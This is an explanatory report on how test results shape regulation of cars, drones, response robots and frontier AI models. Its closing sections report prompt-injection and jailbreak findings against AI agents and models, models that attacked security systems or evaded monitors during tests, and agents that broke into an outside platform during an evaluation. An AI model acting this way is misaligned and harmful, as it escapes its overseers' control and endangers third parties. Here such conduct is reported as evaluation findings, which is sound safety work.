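| AEB pledge, 2016 | None | Speed lost in a braking test | Mainly IIHS | Bad publicity |
| AEB standard, 2024 | NHTSA can order recalls and seek fines | No contact at set speeds | NHTSA | Illegal to sell once the standard applies |
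| EU approval, 2022 | Authorities can refuse approval | Partly measurable | Shared between the maker and the authority | No approval |
| UK authorisation, 2024 Act | Ministers can refuse or withdraw it | A careful and competent driver | Not yet settled | No authorisation |

NHTSA has had the power to set vehicle safety standards since 1966, and by 2015 it had a working test for automatic emergency braking. It still preferred a voluntary pledge until Congress told it to write a rule. An agency that can legally make a test binding may choose not to for years, because a rule takes longer than a pledge, invites lawsuits and annoys the industry.

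American law also requires measurement, since a safety standard must be "stated in objective terms". In 1972 a federal appeals court applied this to a rule on airbags and other automatic restraints. The court accepted that NHTSA could require them but found that the agency had described its test dummy too loosely. Two dummies built to the description could give different results in the same crash, so a maker could not know whether its car would pass. NHTSA had to write a better specification before it could require the restraints. A standard requiring a car to drive as well as a careful person would face the same objection unless the agency could turn it into tests with repeatable results.

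California's DMV can refuse or suspend the permit that companies need to operate self-driving cars on the state's public roads. But it relies on manufacturers to certify that they have tested their vehicles under controlled conditions, instead of testing each car itself, as Singapore does.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits with immediate effect, which ended the company's driverless service in the state. The DMV said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had at first shown officials only the part of the video before the dragging, which the company disputed. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

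## How drone trials fed into aviation rules

The FAA can forbid a drone to fly, a kind of legal power that the federal vehicle proving grounds lacked. But when Congress ordered the first drone test sites in 2012, the agency had no written standard for deciding when a flight beyond the operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS) was safe enough. Congress and the FAA expected the test sites, and later the regulatory sandboxes, to provide evidence for one. By early December 2026, the FAA had records of well over 100,000 trial flights but had not issued a final BVLOS rule.

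### 14,917 flights at seven sites

The FAA built a database, the Mission Logging System, for flights that the test sites made under its certificates. The entries include how long a flight lasted, whether it went beyond the operator's sight and whether there was an accident. GAO compiled these totals from the log:

| Test site | 2015 (from 9 April) | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
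| Virginia | 1,527 | 1,176 | 916 | 760 | 4,379 |
| Texas | 232 | 1,432 | 1,050 | 364 | 3,078 |
| North Dakota | 168 | 1,595 | 448 | 199 | 2,410 |
| New York | 70 | 688 | 633 | 777 | 2,168 |
| Nevada | 66 | 805 | 495 | 90 | 1,456 |
| Alaska | 63 | 309 | 377 | 410 | 1,159 |
| New Mexico | – | 3 | 76 | 188 | 267 |
| All sites | 2,126 | 6,008 | 3,995 | 2,788 | 14,917 |

The FAA proposed Part 107, its first general rule for small drones, in February 2015, before these records begin. The logged flights came too late to shape that proposal, but they could have influenced the final rule of June 2016.

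Part 107 had a much clearer effect on the number of logged flights, which fell by 54% between 2016 and 2018. From August 2016, the rule let operators make simple flights without a test site's certificate, and the sites did not have to log those flights.

Part 107 applied nationwide, but flights fell at only some sites. North Dakota, Texas and Nevada together logged 3,179 fewer in 2018 than in 2016, nearly all of the net decline, while New York, Alaska and New Mexico logged more. FAA officials told GAO that the rule had also changed the kind of research customers wanted, so the sites that had relied on simple flights may have lost the most.

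This change makes the log harder to interpret. If only the difficult flights remained in it, a higher accident rate in 2018 than in 2016 might reflect harder flights rather than worse drones. The FAA also asked the sites to log their Part 107 flights voluntarily, so the totals may include only some of them. An analyst would have to separate out the Part 107 flights before comparing years.

### What the FAA did with the records

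GAO found only a few cases in which the FAA had used test-site data directly. Data from a university research project at one site helped the agency develop a noise standard for certifying drones, though the data did not come from the log. In February 2019, officials also planned to use the log and other test-site data to decide on a company's application to deliver packages.

The sites also influenced policy less formally. The FAA had given them a certificate to fly small drones in uncontrolled airspace almost anywhere in the country. Their general safety record under this certificate was acceptable, which made officials confident enough to give other operators more flexible certificates, for example covering larger areas, without analyzing individual flights in detail.

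In a September 2016 document on collecting and analysing the sites' data, the FAA promised to identify trends, display them on dashboards and share the results. Three years later it still had no plan for the analysis. Officials and site staff agreed that some of the data could be useful. For example, an analyst could match accidents and lost radio links with the drone model and time of day to find out which drones or conditions were riskier. Three sites also gathered potentially useful data that the FAA did not collect from them.

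Officials explained that they had concentrated on their legal duties, such as setting up the sites, and that regular meetings with site staff kept them informed. Those duties included sending Congress a final report on the projects. It was originally due in May 2017, but Congress postponed it by repeatedly extending the programme, which now runs until 2028. In 2020 the FAA expected to deliver the report in late 2023 and did not intend to publish it. Because the report is due only when the trials end, it is of little use to officials who have to write rules before then.

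In January 2020, GAO recommended that the FAA share more about the sites' research. It also recommended that the FAA plan how to analyse the data it already had and consider whether to collect more. The FAA only partly agreed with this second recommendation. It said that it could not make the sites hand over private customers' data beyond what their certificates and agreements required, and that the programme could not supply everything the FAA needed. GAO then reworded the recommendation to cover only data that the FAA had the authority to request.

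The FAA carried out both of GAO's recommendations in 2020, issuing a data analysis plan in September and improving its website, and GAO closed them. One question in the plan was whether the sites' data could help the FAA allow more complex flights. GAO had asked for a plan, so it could close that recommendation before the FAA had answered the question or changed any rule.

### The Integration Pilot Program

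The FAA started the Integration Pilot Program, BEYOND's predecessor, in response to a presidential memorandum. The Department of Transportation chose ten teams of governments and drone companies in May 2018, and nine remained by October 2019. Three of the test sites, in Alaska, North Dakota and Virginia, took part.

The teams flew in ordinary communities, partly to find out whether residents would accept low-flying drones. The trials were also meant to speed up approval of flights that needed individual permission. In 2019 the FAA gave its first air carrier certificates for drone delivery to Wing and UPS. Wing, a sister company of Google, was working with the Virginia team, and UPS was carrying medical samples around a hospital campus in North Carolina. The FAA had written the rules behind those certificates for small airlines and charter companies, so it had to exempt the drone operators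 from requirements that made no sense without a pilot on board.

The programme ended in October 2020 as planned. In February 2022, the FAA's *UAS Comprehensive Plan and Program Alignment* (2022) described to Congress a strategy for applying lessons from one drone programme to another and avoiding duplication. Less than three months later, the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General reported that the completed programme had made progress but that its results "did not fully meet industry and participant expectations" (DOT OIG, 2022).

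The auditors blamed problems with planning, data requirements and the FAA's organisation. Several branches of the agency had to agree on complex flights, and poor coordination and staff turnover frustrated the participants. The FAA also had trouble reconciling safety with innovation. The auditors concluded that BEYOND, the successor programme, had applied some lessons but still had some of the old problems, and that it was unclear when flights beyond visual line of sight would become economically viable across the country. The FAA accepted all six of their recommendations.

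### BEYOND and the human observers

BEYOND's first phase recorded 70,563 flights, 48,383 of them beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), according to *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*, Unmanned Airspace's report on the second audit, published on 30 June 2025.

The total is weak evidence of whether drones can fly on their own, because many BVLOS flights use a visual observer, a person posted along the route who watches the sky and warns the pilot about other aircraft. The pilot cannot see the drone, but an observer can usually see an approaching helicopter. Paying for observers along every route would make most deliveries and inspections too expensive, so companies want to replace them with equipment on the drone or the ground.

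When the auditors reviewed the data, BEYOND participants had made more than 44,000 BVLOS flights. *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) reported that fewer than 763 of these, or about 2%, took place without a visual observer. Companies with individual FAA partnerships had made 85,753 flights, 94% of them BVLOS, and all of these had an observer.

Even the 2% is uncertain. The FAA's data listed one operator as having used visual observers on its BVLOS flights, but the operator told the auditors it had not. The auditors also found conflicting flight totals for another operator and several operators listed under the wrong programme. Staff entered some of the data by hand. A mistake about observers matters much more than a slightly wrong total, because it changes which flights count as evidence for flying without observers.

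BEYOND's participants met only one of its six operational targets. One target was to make eight flights beyond visual line of sight in a month without an observer, and then increase the number. Three of the eight lead participants partly met it, and one participant reached the further goal of making such flights scalable. Half of the participants said the targets did not suit their projects, and all of them blamed immature technology and the lack of a traffic-management system for drones.

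BEYOND's data also had little influence on the FAA's rule-writing. The auditors found that the agency was not using comprehensive data to inform new rules, partly because its offices had not combined their records. The FAA had stopped collecting data on BEYOND's social and economic benefits, one of the programme's stated subjects, because the team writing the rules had decided it no longer needed the data.

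The trials did more for individual permissions than for general rules. Approvals to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023, though this covers all the FAA's routes to approval and not only BEYOND. The time to certify a delivery company fell from an average of two and a half years to between six and eight months. In July 2024 the FAA let several companies fly BVLOS in the same airspace in North Texas, using a shared traffic-management service. An official who has seen one operator's evidence can process a similar application faster, even if nobody has combined the data, but a general rule needs broader evidence because it also applies to operators the FAA has never dealt with.

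### Two participants and 95% of the flights

Two of the eight lead participants accounted for 95% of BEYOND's BVLOS flights, according to McNabb. If that share holds for the final total, those two made about 46,000 flights and the other six made about 2,400, an average of roughly 400 each.

Flights by the same participant tend to resemble one another, because they often use the same drones, crews and routes. After thousands of deliveries to one suburb, another delivery there adds little to what the FAA knows about drones in general. Statisticians can estimate how much such repetition reduces the value of a sample. If a participant makes n flights, they are worth about

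n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent flights, where ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between participants. Nobody has published a value of ρ for BEYOND, but even a small one has a large effect. With ρ at 0.01, a participant with 23,000 flights contributes the equivalent of about 100 independent flights, and one with 400 contributes about 80. The two busy participants would then be worth about 200 independent flights together, and the other six about 480. The 5% of flights from the quieter participants would tell the FAA more about operators in general than the remaining 95%.

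The busy participants' flights are still strong evidence about their own operations. If a delivery company has made 20,000 flights in one suburb, the FAA can learn how often the company's drones lose their radio link there, but it would learn much less about a heavier drone inspecting power lines in an Alaskan winter.

The FAA did not design BEYOND as a representative sample. *Supporting Statement A*, the FAA's justification for collecting the data, describes the flight reports as "not statistical in nature" but intended to inform policy and standards. Such reports are useful for finding practical problems, such as a sensor that fails in fog, but they give a poor estimate of how often something will go wrong once thousands of new operators start flying.

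The inspectors made seven recommendations in the 2025 audit, including new targets, a way to add participants, a single searchable store for flight data and better checks on the data's accuracy. The FAA accepted all seven and planned to carry them out by 31 May 2026.

On 27 August 2026 the government announced BEYOND's second phase, which will bring in up to eight more lead participants, doubling the programme's size. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the new phase will examine flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders. The extra participants could improve the evidence considerably even if they fly little. In the example above, eight newcomers with 400 flights each would add only 3,200 flights but nearly double the number of independent flights.

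### The wait for Part 108

In May 2024 Congress gave the FAA four months to propose a rule for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). The agency missed that deadline, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered it to publish a proposal within 30 days. The FAA published the proposal, known as Part 108, on 7 August, almost 11 months after Congress's deadline.

The proposed rule would allow drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, to fly beyond the operator's visual line of sight at up to 400 feet above the ground (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). The weight limit under Part 107 is 55 pounds. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet technical standards accepted by the FAA, much as American carmakers certify their own cars. Operators would still need a permit or certificate from the FAA, but once they had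 one, they would not need a waiver for each new kind of flight.

In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Major Expansion of FAA BEYOND* (2026), the U.S. Department of Transportation credits the BEYOND trials with "critical real-world operational and safety data" that informed the coming rule, but it does not name any provision that changed. Five weeks before the FAA published its proposal, the auditors had found little use of combined data. Both accounts could be accurate, since officials can learn from particular operators without analysing all the flights together. In that case, the trials' influence on the rule would depend on which operators the officials knew best.

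The trials help least with right of way, one of the most disputed parts of the proposed rule. Crewed aircraft normally have the right of way over drones, but under the proposal an aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would have to give way to a drone in some circumstances. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport, for the controlled airspace around busier airports, and for flights over the most densely populated areas.

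The pilot of a small plane may not see a drone in time to avoid it, so safety also depends on whether the drone can detect a plane that isn't broadcasting its position. If a drone met such a plane once in every 1,000 flights, BEYOND's 48,383 BVLOS flights would include about 48 encounters, but in nearly all of them a human observer could have warned the drone's pilot. The 763 flights without an observer would include fewer than one encounter.

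Some ideas for the rule came from outside the trial flights. In 2021 the FAA convened a committee of drone companies, pilots' groups and others. The committee recommended a similar change to the right-of-way rules in March 2022, when BEYOND was less than 18 months old.

In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal with a notice titled *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. It asked about the right of way and about "electronic conspicuity", equipment that makes an aircraft electronically visible to others. The next month GAO recommended that the FAA set clear responsibilities and technical milestones for ensuring that drones can communicate with other aircraft and avoid them, and the Transportation Department agreed. A broader drone strategy that GAO had recommended earlier was also unfinished. FAA officials told GAO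 in March 2026 that the Transportation Secretary's office was reviewing a revised version.

The FAA sent the final version of Part 108 to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. If it finished the searchable data store by its target date of 31 May, it had less than six weeks to use the data before then. BEYOND's new participants came too late to contribute to the rule.

The law requires the FAA to issue the final rule within 16 months of the proposal, by 7 December 2026. It had not done so by 3 December, when Ryan reported that the review was still under way. If the FAA missed the deadline, the proposal would not automatically take effect, so companies would have to keep applying for waivers and exemptions.

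### Japan's earlier rule

Japan wrote its rules for BVLOS flight sooner. In 2016 a council of officials and companies published a timetable with four levels of drone flight. The council aimed to reach Level 3, BVLOS flights over places with few or no people, by about 2018, and planned Level 4, BVLOS flights over towns, for the 2020s.

Companies tested long drone flights on the Fukushima coast, where the Robot Test Field was under construction. In September 2018 the transport ministry changed its approval criteria to allow flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) without visual observers over sparsely populated areas. That November, Japan Post began flying parcels about 9 kilometres between two post offices in the same region.

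The Japanese parliament amended the aviation law in June 2021 to allow Level 4 flights, and the change took effect on 5 December 2022. An operator needs a certified drone, a pilot with the higher class of licence and the ministry's permission. The first such flight took place in March 2023, when Japan Post delivered a parcel in Okutama, west of Tokyo.

The Robot Test Field contributed directly to this system by publishing a guide to assessing the risks of a drone flight. The ministry refers applicants for Level 4 flights to the guide. The FAA has not yet issued a general rule for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), so no American test site has a comparable role in one.

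Japan's government had set its timetable before most of the trials took place, so the trials mainly helped officials decide what to require and do not by themselves explain why Japan moved faster. Japan's law still requires permission for Level 4 flights, whereas Part 108 is meant to make many BVLOS flights routine. Japan's early rule also led to little flying at first. Only one drone model was certified in Japan when Level 4 flights began, while American companies were already making thousands of deliveries under individual approvals. FAA officials have also argued that trials abroad cannot replace American ones, because U.S. airspace is busier and more complex.

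## How robot test methods became standards

NIST cannot stop anyone from selling or using a robot, but its tests for emergency-response robots have influenced what bomb squads and soldiers use, because some buyers choose robots by their test results. Japan developed tests for robots that help people in homes and care facilities, and used the tests to shape an international safety standard.

### Who asked for NIST's tests

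Tom Haus, a Los Angeles firefighter, saw robots fail to cross the rubble of the World Trade Center after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and later helped the NIST team design tests. Philip Mattson of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) remembered people arriving at disaster sites with robots that rescuers did not know how to use. Both accounts come from a profile of the team by Service to America Medals, an award programme for federal employees.

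The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was the main sponsor of the work, with support from the Justice Department and the Army, according to NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots*. Search-and-rescue teams from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave NIST more than 100 requirements for 13 categories of robot. For each requirement, NIST's engineers needed something they could measure, such as a distance or the number of completed tasks. They built a prototype course, let responders try it at their own training grounds, and refined it at robot competitions, where teams might make over 100 runs.

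NIST then submitted the method to a committee of ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards. Robot manufacturers, emergency responders and test administrators have equal representation on the committee, which makes it harder for manufacturers to get an easy test approved.

Turning test methods into standards is slow. In 2016 ASTM International had 15 standard test methods for response robots and was working to double the number. By May 2026, its *Subcommittee E54.09 on Response Robots* listed 24 active standards, three of which cover terminology, packing and how to describe a robot. Another 28 were still proposals, including tests of driving through mud and cutting a strap.

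### Purchases that used the tests

In 2007, before ASTM had standardized the tests, bomb squads around Washington, DC, held a competition based on an early version and used the results to jointly buy $1 million of robots. They chose one large model and one small one, so that each squad could operate its neighbours' machines. Mobility Engineering's *Using Standardized Test Methods to Develop Unmanned Ground Vehicles* describes the purchase as an early success, though its author worked at an institute that hosts one of the test courses.

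A larger purchase followed in 2011, when the Pentagon's organisation for countering improvised bombs wanted light robots that soldiers could throw. It selected 27 tests to specify the robots. Some of the tests were unfinished, and NIST had to invent one for throwing. In that test, the operator threw the robot over a 2.4-metre wall, drove it to a line on the ground, and used its camera to read hazard labels on a barrel. The operator then threw it over the wall again, for at least ten throws in all. Some makers redesigned their robots' wheels to survive the landings.

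The organisation initially bought about $32 million worth of robots for field testing in Afghanistan. NIST believes the robots would almost certainly have failed there at some point without the redesigns. This is plausible but untested, because nobody sent the original versions to Afghanistan.

NIST reported in 2024 that buyers had used its ground-robot tests to specify more than $60 million worth of robots for dealing with improvised bombs. *The NIST Measurement Science for Robotics and Autonomous Systems (MSRAS) Program* (Saidi, June 2026) put the purchases that NIST had helped to "inform" at more than $300 million. The second figure may include purchases by agencies that looked at the test results but chose mainly on price, so the two figures do not show that use of the tests has grown fivefold.

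In its guide, NIST advises buyers to choose 20 to 30 tests, mark five to ten as priorities, and set a target and a minimum score for each. The maker can then give up some battery life, for example, to save weight. NIST advises against writing a wish list because the wishes often conflict. A squad might ask for a robot that is light, runs all day and can lift a heavy suitcase, and find that nobody makes one. NIST also recommends testing the robots on delivery, in case the maker's demonstration model was unusually good.

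Many local squads buy equipment with federal grants. FEMA's *03OE-07-ROBT*, the robot entry on its list of equipment that grants can pay for, says buyers "should require" makers to have their robots tested and hand over the completed charts. A buyer who insists on the charts will notice if a maker has kept a bad result private. But a squad can ignore this advice and still use the grant.

The rule for breathing apparatus is stricter. In its equipment list, DHS (2015) allowed grants to pay only for sets that the federal institute for workplace safety had certified for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. FEMA could not apply that rule to robots without first setting minimum scores, because the ASTM methods measure a robot's performance but don't certify that it is good enough. A team searching collapsed buildings needs different minimum scores from a bomb squad at an airport.

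NIST's main flying tests for drones have gained influence even though they were still proposals at ASTM in May 2026. The National Fire Protection Association, a private standards body, refers to them in its standard for public-safety drones, and Saidi reports that organisations have used them to certify thousands of pilots. A police department may therefore require a pilot to pass a test that ASTM has not approved.

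### The Robot Safety Center in Tsukuba

Japanese companies were reluctant to sell robots for homes and care facilities. According to the Cabinet Office of Japan, no country had clear safety standards or a certification scheme for them, and companies feared accidents and damage to their reputations.

In 2009 Japan's industry ministry (METI) and NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial research, began a five-year project on robot safety. The project set up the Robot Safety Center in Tsukuba. The Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI), which led the project, studied what happens when a moving robot hits someone at home or in a hospital. Its partners worked on obstacle avoidance, durability and electromagnetic interference. JARI wanted to combine this work into one set of tests while a working group of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was still drafting the robot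 safety standard.

The project divided robots into those that move around by themselves, those that people wear and those that people ride. Its members proposed a draft with the same three types to ISO, which published ISO 13482 on 1 February 2014. JARI says that ISO adopted Japan's proposal. JARI has an interest in saying so, and other countries also debated the text, but the published standard uses the project's three types.

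ISO 13482 requires a robot's maker to list the ways the robot could hurt someone, reduce each risk and check that the protection works, so a good score on a fixed course is not enough. Panasonic's Resyone, for example, is a bed with a section that detaches to become a wheelchair, so its engineers would have to consider whether the two parts could trap a patient's hand. The standard gave few numerical limits, which made it hard for companies to know when they had done enough. ISO did not publish a companion report with test methods until 2020, six years after the standard. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Application of ISO 13482 — Part 1* explains that each method specifies the apparatus, the procedure and the criteria for passing.

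The Tsukuba centre does the testing, and a separate body, the Japan Quality Assurance Organization (JQA), issues the certificates after reviewing the company's design management, risk assessment and test results. This separation is useful because the centre also advises manufacturers. JARI's *Robot Safety Center* helps customers plan tests and obtain certification, and lets them send a product to Tsukuba and watch the tests by video.

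Companies that had taken part in the project had a head start on certification. Cyberdyne's robotic suit was certified under the draft standard in February 2013. The next year, the company obtained the first certificates under the final standard for robots worn by workers and carers, and credited methods from the project (Cyberdyne 2014).

### What a certificate was worth

*Project for developing and evaluating efficacy and safety standards*, by AIST, the national research institute that worked on the project, lists seven certified robots in 2015. By September 2020 there were 17 types, according to slides from Japan's Cabinet Office.

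Growth was slow partly because companies did not need a certificate. METI noted that Japan had no regulations on the safety or effectiveness of care robots. Experts who evaluated the project for NEDO warned that proving a robot safe would not by itself make people buy it, and wanted more cases in which certification helped a business.

Public insurance gave some companies more direct help. In April 2016 the health ministry changed its rules so that long-term care insurance could cover walkers that assist the user uphill and brake downhill. RT Works, whose earlier walker already had an ISO 13482 certificate, began selling a new model the following month. But the new rules describe what a walker must do, such as brake automatically, so the insurance decision is weak evidence that a certificate has commercial value.

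Certification has sometimes helped companies abroad. In December 2017 Honda's walking-assist device received European certification as a medical device. According to Press Release Japan's *Honda Walking Assist Device Receives EC Certificate under Medical Device Directive (MDD)*, Honda used its existing ISO 13482 certification from JQA, which had an agreement with the European certifier.

Japan is still expanding the system. In December 2025 the Japanese Standards Association published guidance for certifying care robots to the Japanese version of the standard. The certifier tests every robot if a company builds only a few to order, but for mass-produced robots it tests a sample and inspects the factory.

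The Fukushima Robot Test Field has affected drone permits, through its guide to flight risks, more than it has affected robot standards. In October 2021 it hosted the disaster-robot contests of the World Robot Summit, which Saidi lists among the competitions connected with NIST's programme. But a common test helps people choose between robots only if they want to buy one. According to Cabinet Office slides from 2020, disaster robots had not come into practical use in Japan, while cleaning and warehouse robots were selling well.

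### The European facilities

The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities sell tests and advice. For example, the maker of a weeding robot can book a field with staff and instruments and receive a report on how many weeds the robot removed and how many crop plants it damaged. Small companies can get a discount.

The report does not count as legal approval. The AI Act mentions the facilities as a source of technical help, but a developer of a high-risk system must still complete a conformity assessment, which shows that a product meets the law. The developer can sometimes do this itself, but otherwise needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. A report from one of the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes has more weight, because notified bodies and market inspectors must take it "positively into account".

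The same limit will exist under the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027. If the weeding robot relies on a self-learning system to stop when a person steps in front of it, the maker will need a notified body, however good the facility's report is. The report could still save time and money if the notified body accepts how the facility ran its tests, which is more likely if both follow a published standard.

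### How a voluntary standard gains force

Being cited in law can give a standard most of the force of a regulation. When the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A maker may use another method but must then prove that it meets those requirements, so most companies follow the standard. The 2014 version of ISO 13482 has this status under the EU's current machinery law.

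A revised standard does not automatically receive that status. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes a second edition, still a final draft in June 2026, that also covers robots for professional use. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists the draft under both the old and the new machinery laws, but warns that such a listing does not mean the Official Journal has cited the standard.

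Other laws can also make a safety certificate nearly useless. ISO 13482 covers machines that people ride, but Japan's traffic laws had no category for devices such as the Segway, so riders could not use them on public roads. Even a maker that had proved its device safe could not sell it there for everyday travel. Tsukuba began trials in a special zone in 2011, and the government extended the arrangement nationwide in 2015, but by 2020 the general rules had hardly changed.

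Courts can also put pressure on companies, because if a robot injures someone, the victim's lawyer can ask why the maker ignored a published safety standard. JARI expected certificates to serve as proof that a company had taken proper precautions, but a certificate seldom settles that question. In the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. The owners argued that most tugs had no radio either, but the court still held them liable. A company that follows a weak or outdated standard could also be held liable.

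Private insurers could charge less for certified robots, but they need evidence that certification reduces claims. Japan has 17 certified types and few serious accidents, so an insurer would have trouble telling whether the certified robots were safer than the rest.

### Where AI evaluation methods stand

No test of frontier models has become an established standard the way NIST's staircase has. The closest American equivalent is NIST's guide to testing methods, which is still a draft in late 2026. The international network of AI testing bodies has finished its first guidance, which is voluntary. In 2025, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a technical specification on testing AI systems in general.

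Shared software has spread faster than any of these documents. CAISI has used AISI's Inspect framework, much as a laboratory in Germany could build NIST's robot-test staircase from the published plans.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Official Journal has no European standard to cite yet, so for now developers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. NIST's robot team, by contrast, had completed test methods, but no law required anyone to use them.

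NIST is also working on the AI inside self-driving cars. According to Saidi's presentation, regulators have no independent way to check whether a car's software makes safe decisions before the car goes on public roads. The team wants to measure whether the software made the best choice available at the time, and has collected data from 80 scenarios on a test road in Virginia. It has not yet turned this work into a standard.

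Standards are harder to write for AI models than for robots, for two reasons. A robot that has practised on NIST's stairs is better at climbing them, but a model that has trained on published questions may only have memorised the answers. Leading models can also outgrow a set of questions within months, while NIST's courses stay useful for years. ASTM's stairs test, for example, dates from 2011 and is still in force.

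A standard could therefore specify how to choose tasks, how many attempts to allow and how to score them, while each evaluator kept its own questions secret and replaced them regularly. Two evaluators might then get different results for the same model because one had written harder questions. To check for this, they would have to exchange some questions or test several of the same models.

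## What follows from a state evaluation of a frontier model

A bomb squad that sees a robot fall on NIST's test stairs can buy a different robot. When AISI or CAISI finds a flaw in a model, it normally tells the developer in private, and the developer decides whether to fix the flaw, mention it in a system card, postpone the release or go ahead unchanged. Neither British law nor US federal law requires a particular response.

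### Flaws that developers fixed

In September 2025 OpenAI described two flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a hidden instruction to the agent could take over the session, control the systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed both flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

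UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports that year on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI fixed some in the product and addressed others by retraining its filters or changing how it enforced its rules. In the same period, Anthropic redesigned a safeguard after American and British evaluators found a general way around it.

These accounts all come from the companies, which have little reason to publicise reports they ignored. The fixes were also relatively easy, mostly changes to the software and filters around a model. If an evaluator finds that the model itself tends to attack strangers, the developer may have to retrain it, which takes much longer.

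### Releases that went ahead

In 2024 the American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases by using publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat such safeguards. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their findings in November.

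OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 disclosed that AISI had found a jailbreak that evaded every layer of the model's safeguards. OpenAI released the model while still working on a patch, arguing that anyone developing such an attack would set off many alerts and eventually lose their account. OpenAI alone made this judgement, which may have been reasonable.

The evidence on GPT-6 Astra was harder to interpret, because the state's test results conflicted with the developer's. In AISI's simulations, Astra attacked outsiders much more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports tests of whether a model stuck on a hard hacking task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date and released it on 3 September.

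Both sets of results could be accurate. OpenAI emphasised Astra's compliance with explicit restrictions, and a model may comply with a stated limit but behave worse without one. Astra's suspicion that AISI's simulation was not real may also have affected the result. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how its test related to the model's training. It added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". No American or British authority could require OpenAI to resolve the disagreement before the release.

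### Delays that OpenAI chose

OpenAI had already postponed Astra by then, but it did so because of its own tests. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to make its systems more secure. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration.

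The company's internal rules required the delay. They define a "Critical" level of cyber ability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided that Astra had reached this level, strengthened its safeguards and then judged them good enough. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

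OpenAI halted the rollout of another model on 28 September over safety concerns. These delays show that a developer can take its own test results seriously at some commercial cost. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results, and it could change any of these without asking a government.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, on 2 June 2026, according to the official text in the Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which the government filed on 4 June and published on 5 June. Secondary sources may give other dates because Trump issued a related national security memorandum on 5 June and had planned to sign an earlier draft of the order on 21 May. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he rejected that draft hours before the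 planned signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found only one substantive change in the final order, which cut the government's early access to a model from 90 days to at most 30.

Much of the order is about defence against hackers. It directs agencies to protect their own networks, prosecutors to prioritise crimes that involve hacking with AI, and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate fixes for software flaws.

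Section 3 orders a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of frontier models and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". It also orders a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners". These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, will get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may have to wait longer than that.

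The order does not set a pass mark or require a developer to fix anything the government finds. It states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Because the threshold depends on cyber ability, the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but gave good advice on making a pathogen.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks.

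### The framework that companies could read but not copy

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. On 3 August a White House official said that it had been completed by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House would not release the framework itself either, although it is unclassified, as Constantin pointed out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

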